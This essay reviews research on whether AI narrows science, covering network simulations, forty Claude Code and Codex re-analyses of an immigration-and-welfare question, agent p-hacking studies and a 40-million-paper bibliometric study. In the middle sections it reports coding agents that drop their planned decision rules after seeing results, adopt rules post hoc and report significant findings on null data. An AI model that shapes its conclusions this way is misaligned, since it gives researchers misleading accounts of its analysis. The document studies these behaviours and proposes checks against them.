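Zollman then simulated groups of up to about a dozen researchers, varying whose results each one saw. Groups in which everyone saw all the results reached the truth less often than groups arranged in a ring, where each researcher saw only two neighbours' results. The fully connected groups were much faster when they succeeded. Among all possible networks of up to six people, the sparser ones were generally slower but more reliable, because a run of misleading results influenced fewer researchers. An AI oracle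 that gave every researcher the same summary of the latest results would push a community towards the faster, less reliable, fully connected network.

But communities also need to agree eventually, and Zollman warned in a 2010 paper, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, that variety can last too long. In a later review (*Beliefs and Social Networks*, 2025), Zollman says that whether more connections help depends on what people are trying to learn.

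### A simulation of research teams that use AI

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, August 2026) adds AI tools to a model of this sort. Each simulated community has 100 agents, which represent research teams working on the same problem. An agent's strategy consists of 20 yes-or-no decisions. For teams developing a drug, these might include which machine-learning method to use, which animal to test on and how to involve local people in a trial.

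A strategy's score is the average of 20 contributions, one for each decision, and each contribution also depends on *K* other decisions (five or nine). For example, a machine-learning method may help only if the team has made the right assumptions about its patients. An agent can therefore get stuck with a strategy that no single change would improve, even though a very different one would score higher.

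AI can help with the ten computational decisions but not with the other ten. The researchers varied how separate the two halves are. When *K* is nine, the value of each decision depends on itself and nine others. At a modularity of 1, all ten are in the same half. At 0.6, only six are, so a computational choice that suits one team may be wrong for another.

In each round, an agent does one of three things:

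- With a probability of 10 or 20 per cent, it looks at its neighbours in a random network and copies the best one's whole strategy if that would raise its own score.
- If it doesn't look at its neighbours, it may ask the AI tool, and it accepts the advice if that raises its score. The researchers varied how often this happens from 12.5 to 87.5 per cent of these rounds.
- Otherwise it changes one decision at random, from the 5, 10 or 15 in which it has expertise, and keeps the change if it helps.

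Each action uses up the round even if it produces nothing. The researchers ran every combination of settings 1,000 times, with and without AI. Nearly every community settled on one shared strategy, so they compared how good that strategy was and how long the agents had tried different ones first.

The simplest AI tool gives everyone the same advice, which is to copy the computational half of the best strategy in the community. This reduced variety in every setting, by 25 per cent on average, but the effect on scores depended on the problem. When modularity was 0.8 or more and agents used the tool in moderation, communities with AI finished with better strategies than those without. At 0.7 or below, the tool made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm. The effect also depended on agents' expertise. Those that knew only 5 of the 20 decisions kept a small advantage to the end, while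 those that knew 15 started faster but often finished behind communities with no AI.

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two reasons. Agents rushed to copy an early leader before anyone had found something better, much as Zollman's well-connected researchers did. Also, when the two halves of the problem depended on each other, the advice often didn't fit the rest of an agent's strategy, so the agent wasted a round it could have spent exploring.

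They then tried two remedies. Drawing the advice at random from the top tenth of agents helped only when the two halves were largely separate. A personalised tool, which finds the one computational decision each agent would gain most by changing given its other choices, worked much better. It improved results even on entangled problems, and with light use it kept as much variety as without AI, or slightly more. The gains grew when agents focused their own exploration on decisions that AI could not help with. Moderate use beat heavy use for every kind of tool.

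The personalised tool is idealised, because it knows each team's full strategy and exactly what any change would do. A version that sometimes erred did slightly worse, with the same overall pattern. A larger simplification is that agents know at once whether advice has helped them, so bad advice only wastes their time. Louis and Dubova (2026) point out in *Nothing Deceives Like Success* that the quality of an explanation is hard to assess in real science. Nobody noticed that Claude Code had used an outdated definition of California's voting policy until Straus audited the work by hand. Ill-fitting advice therefore probably does more harm in practice than in the simulation. Every team in the model also works on the same problem, so the model can show AI narrowing the methods scientists use but not the questions they ask. Identical advice unsurprisingly makes teams more alike, and the useful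 finding is that this sometimes helps.

### Psychology and institutions

Messeri and Crockett combine claims about how scientists think with claims about how science is organised, which need different evidence. The psychological claims are that scientists will trust AI as they trust an expert, that this trust will make them overrate their understanding, and that they will therefore not notice research narrowing. The cited experiments support the second claim fairly well for students and members of the public. They are weaker evidence about scientists using a tool in their own field, and Messeri and Crockett list whether expertise protects against illusions of understanding as an open question.

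Overconfidence also existed before AI. In *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. Critics think they overstate the problem. *Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* objects that they mistake the limits of individuals for failures of the system. In *Bounded Understanding Is Still Understanding*, Yu, Ariens and Vanhasbroeck (2026) prefer to call partial understanding bounded rather than illusory. The first objection matters here because a community can know things that no member fully understands.

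The institutional claims are that methods that need few resources spread, that tools give many teams the same hidden assumptions, and that other approaches lose people and money. These could be true even if no scientist had any illusions. Kitcher's chemists reason correctly about the methods, and the simulated agents always have their exact scores, yet variety falls in both cases. Zollman describes a similar case in which people each privately draw a few marbles from a bag, then announce in turn whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If the first three say red, a fourth who drew two blues and a red should also say red, and so will everyone after her. The whole group can end up wrong although nobody made an error.

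The institutional claims are therefore the stronger part of the argument. Illusions would mainly explain why a community is slow to correct itself. Even scientists who fully understood their own overconfidence would still crowd into the method that earned them publications, so the remedy would have to include funding for other methods.

### Could AI widen the forms of research?

Kevin Munger, whose worry about endless papers is part of the critics' case, also thinks AI could make social science more varied. In *AI Allows More Diversity in the Forms of Social Science*, a 2026 book chapter, he blames the present uniformity on the peer-reviewed PDF, the only kind of contribution for which social scientists get formal credit. Each PDF has to contain a literature review, a theory, methods, results and a story that connects them. The internet could have changed this, he writes, but scholars put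 their paper journals online instead.

He suggests three other forms. The first is a database that records the parts of each study separately, such as its theory, method and source of variation, along with how the researchers combined them. Many papers, for example, use rainfall as a natural experiment, and each assumes that rain affects the outcome only through the route its author is studying. These assumptions cannot all be true, and putting the papers side by side exposes the conflict. Finding such cases used to take painstaking human work, but AI could do it for the whole literature. The second form, which Hall also wants, is a result that stays current, such as a public dashboard that tracks hostility between American political parties and updates with each new survey. The third is a large shared experiment, in which many labs vary the conditions of, say, online discussions between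 people who disagree, and pool the data without writing a separate paper for each variation.

This is a good reply to the assumption that AI must produce more of the same papers. It is a weaker reply to Messeri and Crockett, who worry most about questions that researchers cannot quantify, because all three forms are quantitative. The database could even add to the problem if researchers used only its categories. In the simulation's terms, Munger wants to make social science more modular, the condition under which uniform AI advice helps most. But Fazelpour and colleagues stress that deciding which parts of a problem are separable is difficult and often contested. Munger complains that researchers neglect the links between the parts of a study, so his scheme depends on the database recording those links well.

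He admits that careers are the main obstacle. Young researchers without permanent jobs can't risk working on contributions that hiring committees ignore, and they far outnumber the available posts. A form that makes research easier may only increase the competition. He sees no way to solve this from within science.

### What evidence would count against the argument

Researchers could test the psychological claims directly by asking scientists to rate their understanding of an analysis that AI had done for them, then having them explain it and predict how changing one assumption would affect the result. If their ratings were as accurate as those of scientists who had done the work by hand, the illusion of explanatory depth would not be a problem specific to AI.

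The natural way to test whether AI narrows science is to compare the topics and methods of scientists who adopt it with those of similar scientists who don't. The study of 40 million papers that Farrell cites attempts this for topics. To test methods, experimenters can give many AI analysts the same question and dataset and see whether their choices vary as much as those of human teams. Evidence that variety held steady or grew as AI spread would seriously weaken the argument.

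Evidence of narrowing would not prove harm, since some communities in the simulation lost variety and found better answers. Critics would also need to show that the concentrated fields later had more failed findings, or that an approach those fields had dropped turned out to be right.

The illusion of exploratory breadth could make the argument hard to refute, because supporters can dismiss any apparent growth in topics as part of the illusion. To avoid this, they need to say in advance what they expect to disappear. Messeri and Crockett come close when they say that questions about subjectivity and nuance are most at risk, especially in the human sciences. That prediction would be wrong if ethnography and interview research kept their share of jobs, grants and journal pages while AI spread through the social sciences.

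## Forty AI analyses of one social-science question

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, tested whether AI narrows scientific methods by giving Claude Code and Codex a question that 73 human teams had already worked on. Each agent analysed it twenty times, starting afresh each time. A single run tried more methods than a single human team, but an agent's twenty runs varied less than the analyses of twenty human teams. The experiment also showed that an agent can draw the opposite conclusion from much the same numbers, a problem the monoculture argument does not cover.

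### What 73 human teams found

The human analyses come from an earlier project, reported in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022). In it, 161 researchers in 73 teams all tested the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The economists Alberto Alesina and Edward Glaeser used a version of this old and influential idea to explain why social security differs between North America and Europe.

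Every team received the same data. The International Social Survey Programme, a survey of attitudes in many countries, asks people whether the government should be responsible for jobs, health care, old-age support, unemployment support, reducing income differences and housing. The usable data covered 31 countries and up to five survey years between 1985 and 2016. The organisers added two measures of immigration: immigrants' share of the population (the stock) and the net change in that share (the flow). The teams began by reproducing a 2014 study by David Brady and Ryan Finnigan, which had mostly not found the effect. Then each team designed its own test and filed a plan before running it. Everyone who finished became a co-author regardless of their results, so nobody needed a striking result to be included.

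Seventy-one teams produced usable estimates, from 1,253 statistical models. A little over half of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. A quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, and 17 per cent were significantly positive. The teams' verdicts also conflicted. Sixteen teams gave separate verdicts for stock and flow, which made 89 in all. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that these data could not test it.

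To explain the spread, Breznau and colleagues catalogued the decisions behind every model, such as which countries to include and how to combine the six questions, and surveyed the researchers about their expertise and their views on immigration. These factors left 95 per cent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. They found no significant link between researchers' attitudes and their results, but in 2026 Breznau and the economist George Borjas reanalysed the data and concluded that ideology had affected the results considerably, by shaping a handful of modelling choices.

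Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, thinks the project makes social science look worse than it is. Two measures of immigration, six policies and many possible sets of countries amount to several hypotheses, so the results should be expected to vary. Most estimates were close to zero, as Brady and Finnigan had found, so the project could count as a successful replication. Much of the variation was also within teams, and papers routinely report variation of that kind. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, agreed that hypotheses and measurement need care, but said they had wanted to recreate a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable, rather than to replicate the earlier study or find the best test.

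Their dispute matters for AI because variety in analyses is worth protecting only if it contains real alternatives. Including or excluding poorer countries is a real choice, since the hypothesis might hold in some places and not others. Variation that nobody can trace to a recorded decision is more likely to be noise, and science would lose little if AI removed it.

### How the agents did the task

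Alizadeh and colleagues ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Each run had its own data folder, no memory of earlier runs, and no human help. The agent wrote a research plan of at most 750 words before analysing the data. It then wrote and ran the code, produced a table of estimates, and wrote a conclusion, which had to give one of three verdicts: support, lack of support, or not testable. Like the human teams, the agents started with the information that the 2014 study had found no general effect.

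The researchers used three versions of the instructions. The neutral version only described the task. The biased version began by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and who favoured tougher immigration laws. The confirmatory version told it to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Each agent ran twenty times with each version, for a total of 120 runs, forty of them neutral. For comparison, the researchers drew twenty of the human teams at random.

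An analysis has two layers. The *design layer* is the set of choices that produce the estimates: which countries and survey years to use, how to measure immigration and support for policies, which statistical model to fit, and which checks to run. The *verdict layer* is the step from the estimates to a statement about the hypothesis. A decision rule should connect the two, such as "support the hypothesis if at least four of the six estimates are negative and statistically significant". Reports about AI and methods usually concern the design layer, because specifications are easy to count and coefficients are easy to compare, but hurried readers mainly see the verdict.

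### More analyses in each run, less variety across runs

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues reported in *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science* (draft, May 2026) that in the neutral runs Claude Code produced 1,058 specifications and Codex produced 359. The last three columns of the table show the percentage of estimates in each category, with every team or run weighted equally.

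| | Specifications | Mean per run or team | Significantly negative | Not significant | Significantly positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 20 runs | 1,058 | 52.9 | 19.3 | 76.8 | 3.8 |
| Codex, 20 runs | 359 | 17.9 | 23.4 | 60.8 | 15.8 |
| Human researchers, 20 teams | 342 | 15.9 | 22.1 | 58.5 | 19.4 |

The human mean of 15.9 specifications per team comes from the draft, although 342 specifications from twenty teams would average 17.1. The number of specifications varied a lot between AI runs. One Claude Code run produced 107, while three Codex runs stopped after two each. Claude Code also produced far more specifications than its plans implied, which was about 20 per run.

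The agents' estimates mostly overlapped with the human ones. The researchers compared them using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. For jobs, unemployment and income differences, neither agent's estimates differed significantly from the humans'. Claude Code's estimates differed significantly on health and housing, and Codex's on old age. The composite scale, which combines several questions into a single measure of support for social policy, was the only outcome on which both agents differed from the human teams. On that scale, the agents' estimates clustered more tightly around the middle. The researchers suspect that both agents built the scale from much the same questions every time, whereas human teams chose different sets for theoretical reasons.

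This overlap is weaker evidence of agreement than it may seem. Claude Code's distance from the humans was 0.22 for jobs, which was not a significant difference, and 0.21 for housing, which was, so the tests can miss differences of that size. Also, if immigration has almost no effect on these attitudes, any competent analysis will give estimates near zero, whether a human or an AI does it.

The May draft concluded that Codex matched human variety in methods and Claude Code far exceeded it, which its authors took as a challenge to worries about homogenisation. The June paper opens with a different result. It compares variety in three ways: how much of the range of possible decisions a run or team covers, how much its own specifications differ from one another, and how evenly it spreads its choices. On all three, one agent run beats one human team. But repeated runs of the same agent are less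 diverse than a group of human teams, and pooling the two agents does not change this. Matching runs and teams on the number of specifications does not change it either. (The June paper's discussion section still repeats the older, more cheerful reading.)

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose there are six reasonable sets of countries to study. Each human team tries two of them, and different teams pick different pairs. Every agent run tries the same four. Each run then tries twice as many sets as each team, but twenty teams together will probably cover all six, while twenty runs will cover only four.

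Half the Claude Code runs used only the 13 rich countries of the original study, compared with a quarter of the human teams. A quarter of the human teams included Eastern Europe, but only 10 per cent of Claude Code's runs and 5 per cent of Codex's did. The agents' instructions told them to focus on advanced welfare-state democracies, which may explain part of the gap. Of the 174 methodological decisions the researchers tracked, 32 appeared in human models but in neither agent's. Only four were much more common in the agents' models, such as controlling for a country's income per person, which both agents did every time and people did in 8 per cent of models.

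The Jaccard similarity of two models is the number of decisions they share divided by the number that appear in either one. The median was 0.70 between two Codex models but about 0.45 between two Claude Code models, the same as between two models built by people. The two agents' models were more similar to each other (0.55) than to people's models (0.38 for Claude Code and 0.45 for Codex), as one would expect if different companies' language models learn from much the same literature.

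Some contrasts in the paper are less secure because the researchers extracted the agents' decisions with pattern-matching software but took the human figures from the earlier project's records. For example, the paper reports that Claude Code put stock and flow into its main model together and that no sampled human team did. But the appendix records both measures in about a third of the human models, with one of the two listed as a control variable, and in none of Claude Code's. The reported difference may come from how the decisions were coded.

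A further test suggests that some of the unexplained variation among human analysts may come from incomplete descriptions of methods. The researchers asked the agents to reproduce 72 coefficients from the 2014 study with different amounts of information. When given the original code, both agents matched the published estimates, as Claude Code had done with Hall's vote-by-mail study. When given only descriptions of the methods, they usually got the direction and significance of an effect right, but Claude Code matched the exact published figures for fewer than 1 per cent of coefficients. The May draft attributes the failures to choices that the 2014 article did not describe, such as how to treat the survey code for respondents who had not stated an income. The agents made different reasonable guesses in different runs. People reading the same article would also have to guess, and the resulting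 variation adds nothing to science.

For a single study, the agents look like an improvement. Most published papers come from one team that reports a few specifications, and an agent that tries fifty gives readers a better idea of how much the result depends on the choice of specification. The harm would appear across a field if hundreds of teams used the same agent and it left out the same options every time.

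### The same estimates, opposite verdicts

Suppose an agent has estimated how immigration affects support for each of the six policies. The numbers below are invented, but their size is typical of the experiment. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if immigration had no effect.

| Policy | Estimated effect | p-value |
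|---|---|---|
| Jobs | −0.012 | 0.03 |
| Health care | −0.004 | 0.45 |
| Old-age support | −0.003 | 0.60 |
| Unemployment support | −0.010 | 0.04 |
| Income differences | −0.006 | 0.20 |
| Housing | +0.001 | 0.85 |

One of Claude Code's neutral plans required at least four of the six estimates to be negative and significant at the 5 per cent level. Only two are, so the verdict is lack of support. Another analyst, using the same estimates, might require only that most of them point in the predicted direction. Five of the six do, so the verdict would be support.

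The majority rule produces far more false positives than the strict rule. If immigration had no effect and the six estimates were independent, each would be negative half the time, and at least four would be negative 34 per cent of the time (22 of the 64 possible combinations of signs). The majority rule would then support a false hypothesis about one time in three. The rate would be higher in practice, because the same people answer all six questions and the estimates tend to move together. Under the same assumptions, the strict rule would support a false hypothesis about six times in a million. But it would also miss a small real effect, so analysts can disagree in good faith about how strict the rule should be, though they should choose it before they see the estimates.

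Claude Code reached a supportive verdict in 2 of 20 neutral runs and in 18 of 20 runs under the confirmatory prompt. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7 to 26.0 per cent, which is within the range of chance for twenty runs. The prompt may have affected the estimates, but far too little to explain the change in verdicts. Codex's supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

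In three of the confirmatory runs, the AI openly loosened its standards. In one, it adopted a rule after seeing the results and declared support because 16 of 18 estimates were in the expected direction. In another, it acknowledged that its conclusion was "sensitive to the choice of summary statistic" but relied on a loose count instead of its planned test, which was not significant. In the third, it relied on a p-value of 0.10.

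Alizadeh and colleagues attribute most of the shift to missing rules. Eleven of the neutral plans stated a decision rule, compared with eight of the confirmatory plans. Of the twelve confirmatory runs without a rule, at least ten ended in support. Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 20 confirmatory runs ended in support, including at least six of the eight that stated a rule. The difference was larger in how many conclusions referred back to a rule in the plan, which fell from ten in the neutral runs to two in the confirmatory runs. Some confirmatory runs stated a rule and then did not use it, so asking an agent for a plan is not enough. A researcher could put the rule into the analysis script, so that the code computes the verdict, or check the conclusion against the plan by hand.

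Codex responded differently, using either-or rules in more of its confirmatory runs. These rules accept the hypothesis if the estimate for either stock or flow is negative and significant. With two independent tests, such a rule roughly doubles the chance of false support, from 2.5 to 5 per cent, without lowering the threshold for either test.

The biased prompt had much less effect than the confirmatory one. Both agents' average estimate went from −0.008 to −0.007, which is no detectable change and, if anything, runs against the belief they were given. Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 and Codex's from 3 to 4, which could easily be chance. Human teams' estimates showed more of a link to their views. The third of teams with the most anti-immigration views had an average estimate of −0.013, compared with −0.001 for the middle third.

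The confirmatory result needs some caution. The prompt asked for results that fitted the hypothesis, so Claude Code was following an instruction, and nobody gave human teams the same instruction for comparison. People's verdicts also differ from what their numbers support without any prompting. Among the 73 teams, the share of a team's tests that supported its conclusion explained only about a third of the differences in verdicts. The baseline of 10 per cent also depends on the researchers' own reading of the conclusions. In the appendix, their software assigned a supportive conclusion to about 61 per cent of Claude Code's models and 67 per cent of Codex's. Two or three supportive runs out of twenty could not produce figures that high.

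### Do agents p-hack?

An analyst can report every estimate and still mislead readers about what the estimates show. P-hacking happens earlier, in the choice of which analysis to report, and newer agents are prone to it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked each for a compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54 and 98 per cent of the time, compared with the 5 per cent expected from a test chosen in advance. The rate was 54 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88 per cent for GPT-6.1-Sol. The request invites a search for a significant result, but the correct answer was that there was no effect.

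Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of analyses they had run. This does not fix the problem, because the agents chose which analyses to run, and so which ones to count, after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on something nobody can do with a human analyst, which is to erase their memory and make them start again:

1. The agent analyses the data and reports an analysis with a p-value, *p*.
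2. The researcher draws many smaller random samples from the data and runs the agent's code on each. Some samples give a p-value at least as low as *p*, and the others do not.
3. Fresh copies of the agent receive these samples with the original prompt. The researcher records how often they pick the same analysis: a share *a* of the time on the favourable samples and a share *b* on the rest.
4. The corrected p-value is *p* × *a* / (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*).

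If the agent picks the analysis equally often whether or not it looks good, *a* equals *b* and the p-value does not change. But if *p* is 0.03 and the agent picks the analysis 60 per cent of the time when it looks good and 20 per cent when it does not, the corrected value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant.

In simulations the method brought false positives down to nearly 5 per cent. It needs many reruns, and it works poorly with a vague request because the agent may rarely pick the same analysis twice. It also cannot correct for a researcher who reads the result, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Applied to the immigration data, it showed that a smaller model, GPT-6-Luna, chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, even though the model had explicitly tried to limit its search. On data from a famous minimum-wage study,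 Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification whether or not the result was significant. Even a perfect correction would not fix the verdict layer, because an AI can report a valid p-value and still draw a misleading conclusion.

Hall's group had studied p-hacking in February. In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Samuel Asher, Janet Malzahn and four co-authors, including Hall, tested whether the agents would hunt for a significant result when a researcher wanted one. The agents generally resisted plain requests to do so, but the team could still get them to p-hack. Such resistance should protect careless researchers more than it hinders determined ones. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026), a later paper that cites the study, distinguishes its factual and tonal forms in statistical work. This distinction is close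 to the one between estimates and verdicts, and Claude Code's confirmatory runs mostly failed on verdicts.

### Twenty runs are not twenty scientists

The forty runs test one hypothesis on one dataset, and any effect of immigration is hard to detect in a survey of attitudes in a few dozen countries. A question with a large, disputed effect might show a clearer difference between agents and people. The models are also out of date, and conclusions about how one model behaves under one prompt may not hold for the model that replaces it. Other researchers had used political personas to vary agents' analyses of this same immigration question, but when Gunsilius and colleagues tried personas on newer models, the results hardly changed.

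A more basic limit is that the experiment treats two different sources of variety alike. Twenty runs of Claude Code differ because a language model's output is partly random, while twenty human teams differ because their members trained in different fields, have read different things and hold different theories of why people support the welfare state. One human team refused to continue after deciding that the survey questions could not measure the concept reliably. An agent's random variation may match human variety on a list of 174 decisions and still never produce an objection of that kind. Social research is also unusual in accepting several incompatible approaches at once, which Alizadeh, Margetts and colleagues call epistemic pluralism. Even the human benchmark contains only part of this pluralism, because every team did statistics on the same survey. The experiment therefore cannot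 address Messeri and Crockett's fear for questions that cannot be quantified.

It may exaggerate the danger in another respect. All twenty runs received identical instructions, but real researchers would give an agent different ones and argue with its plan. That should restore some of the variety, depending on how much their ideas influence the analysis. When the agents were told to hold a strong view on immigration, their estimates did not shift, which is slight evidence that opinions, at least, may have no influence. If that holds generally, delegating analysis to agents could remove some of the political bias that Borjas and Breznau found in human teams, along with some of the disagreement that comes from seeing a problem differently.

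## What 40 million papers show about AI and the range of research topics

In the immigration experiment, the researchers set the question and the agents chose only how to answer it. Finding out whether AI changes which questions scientists ask requires looking at what scientists publish. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, is the best-known attempt to do this and the study of 40 million papers that Farrell cited. Hao, Xu and colleagues compared papers that used AI with papers that did not, and concluded that AI helps scientists' careers while narrowing science as a whole.

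### How the researchers found AI papers

Hao and colleagues selected 41.3 million English-language papers from OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work. The papers were published between 1980 and March 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods. They also left out the social sciences, so the results apply to fields like political science only by analogy.

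To sort the papers, they trained BERT, an early language model from Google, as a classifier:

1. They gathered papers in the six sciences that had appeared in eight AI journals and conferences, as examples of AI research. A random 1 per cent of the remaining papers served as examples of everything else.
2. One copy of BERT learned to tell the two groups apart from titles and another from abstracts. The researchers averaged their answers.
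3. They ran the classifier on the whole database and looked for other journals and conferences that it rated as mostly AI. Papers from these became new examples for a second round of training.
4. The final version labelled every paper.

It found 310,957 papers that used AI, or 0.75 per cent of the total. The most common methods included convolutional neural networks, which recognise patterns in images, and principal component analysis, a statistical technique more than a century old.

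Twelve experts then checked a sample of 1,320 papers. Three of them judged each paper without seeing the classifier's answer, and they agreed almost perfectly. Measured against their majority verdicts, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the classifier flagged. One of its mistakes was to flag a geology paper about "deep" uncertainty, which had nothing to do with deep learning.

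The score may overstate how well the classifier works. A random sample of 1,320 papers would contain only about ten that used AI, too few to grade the classifier separately on each science and period, as the researchers did. Their sample must have held many more, and a classifier that does well on such a sample can do worse when fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI.

Titles and abstracts also omit many uses of AI. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) searched for AI methods in about 350,000 articles from *PLOS One*, a large general journal. They found AI in 2.1 per cent of the articles when they searched only the abstracts and in 7.6 per cent when they searched the full texts, though the second figure may include some false positives. Hao and colleagues' AI papers are therefore probably those in which AI was prominent enough to mention in the title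 or abstract.

### What scientists gain

Papers that used AI received about twice as many citations a year as papers that did not. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. The researchers treated a paper's last author as the project's leader, as is usual in these sciences, and estimated that newcomers who used AI took 7.33 years to reach that position, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. Teams on AI papers had 1.33 fewer people on average, and junior scientists accounted for about two-thirds of that difference.

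The threefold and fivefold figures compare very different people. The study counts a scientist as an AI user if they have published an AI paper, and someone who publishes a lot has more chances to do so. If every paper had the same 0.75 per cent chance of using AI, a scientist with three papers would have a 2 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and one with thirty papers would have a 20 per cent chance. Prolific scientists would be counted as AI users more often even if AI gave them no benefit.

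Hao and colleagues tested for this in the supplementary notes to the paper's preprint. They compared about 11,000 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers with others who had done equally well until then but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users received 24 per cent more citations and published 10 per cent more papers. These are much better estimates of AI's effect on a career, although the two groups may still have differed in ambition, skills or laboratory budgets.

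### How to measure a range of topics

To compare the range of topics, the researchers used SPECTER 2.0, an embedding model trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. It converts a paper's title and abstract into 768 numbers, which serve as coordinates, so that papers with similar meanings have similar positions. The researchers then found the centroid, or average position, of a group of papers and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. They call this distance the group's *knowledge extent*.

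This invented example uses only two dimensions. The first runs from laboratory work (0) to hospital care (10), and the second from rare diseases (0) to common ones (10). Each collection below contains five medical papers and has its centroid at (5, 5).

| Collection | Positions | Distances from the centroid | Knowledge extent | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | (5, 5), (2, 5), (8, 5), (5, 1), (5, 9) | 0, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
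| Narrower | (5, 5), (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 2), (5, 8) | 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 | 3 | 1.6 |
| Four alike, one outlier | (4, 5) four times, (9, 5) | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 | 4 | 1.6 |

The narrower collection has a smaller knowledge extent, as it should. But the collection with four identical papers scores as high as the varied one, because the measure depends only on the farthest paper. Hao and colleagues therefore also calculated entropy, which is lower when papers are concentrated in a few areas.

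A larger group is likely to contain a more distant outlier, so the researchers compared groups of equal size. In each science they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random, measured both groups, and repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent of the AI papers was 4.63 per cent smaller than that of the others. The gap appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70 per cent of over 200 sub-fields. Entropy was also lower for the AI papers in every science.

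The paper's abstract states that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied by 4.63%", but the figure comes from comparing papers that used AI with papers that did not. More than 99 per cent of the papers in the study did not use AI, and their range of topics is as wide as it was. Science as a whole narrows only if scientists write AI papers instead of the more varied papers they would otherwise have written, and the comparison cannot show whether they do. Others have repeated the abstract's claim, including the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth (2026), who writes in *AI won't fix a broken system* that the range of topics under investigation shrinks by nearly 5 per cent.

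The method could also produce part of the gap. The classifier identifies AI papers by the language in their titles and abstracts, and SPECTER 2.0 places papers using the same text. Papers that share any conspicuous feature will tend to sit closer together than papers in general, and this is probably true of papers about mice or papers that use electron microscopes. To interpret a gap of 4.63 per cent, one would need to know how narrow the range is for papers that share some other popular method. The supplementary notes compare AI with nanotechnology on citations, but not on range.

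### Lonely crowds

Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper engaged with each other 22 per cent less than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They measured engagement as the share of pairs of citing papers in which the later one cites the earlier. Five citing papers form ten pairs, for example, so if the later paper cites the earlier one in three of them, engagement is 30 per cent. Many papers cite one famous AI paper, but few of them cite each other. Citations to AI papers were also more unequal, with a larger share going to a few papers. The researchers call these groups "lonely crowds" because many teams work on a popular problem without taking much notice of one another, so some of them duplicate work.

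To look for duplication, the researchers examined 590 million pairs of papers that cited the same earlier work. Pairs that did not cite each other were usually further apart in topic than pairs that did, but the closest pairs without a citation were 77 per cent closer together than the closest pairs with a citation. This is thin evidence that some teams were unknowingly doing nearly the same research. There were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer. A database may also list a preprint and its journal version as separate papers, which would look like similar work by two teams unaware of each other.

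Low engagement also has a harmless explanation. If a cancer researcher and a geologist both use the same image-recognition method, they will cite the paper that introduced it but have no reason to cite each other. Citations to a useful tool naturally form this star pattern. The papers that cited an AI paper did cover a slightly wider range (3.46 per cent) than those that cited a non-AI paper. The 22 per cent probably includes both users of a shared tool and real lonely crowds, and measuring the share of each would require a comparison with other papers about methods.

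### Does AI cause the narrowing?

Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect. One alternative explanation is that scientists use AI more in topics with abundant data. The team tested this by calculating the share of AI papers in each of 1,883 topics and looking for what predicted it. The abundance of data did, but a topic's earlier citations and funding did not, nor did its disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing its predecessors. The correlation between data abundance and the share of AI papers rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then.

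The measure of data abundance is crude, because it counts how often words such as "data" and "dataset" occur in a topic's titles and abstracts, and AI papers use those words a lot themselves. A correlation of 0.43 also accounts for less than a fifth of the differences between topics. Still, the result fits the researchers' explanation that AI pulls attention towards questions with plenty of data and away from questions where data are necessarily scarce, such as how natural phenomena originated. It also fits the opposite explanation, that cheap gene sequencing and satellite images attracted scientists to data-rich topics, and those scientists then found AI useful.

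The researchers answer that the gap persists among topics with similar amounts of data. They divided the topics into ten tiers for each factor, and AI papers still covered a narrower range within every tier. Differences in data between topics therefore probably don't fully explain the gap, but the tiers are based on a rough measure, and the test considers only one factor at a time. Following the same research groups before and after they adopted AI, as the researchers did for careers, would be more convincing.

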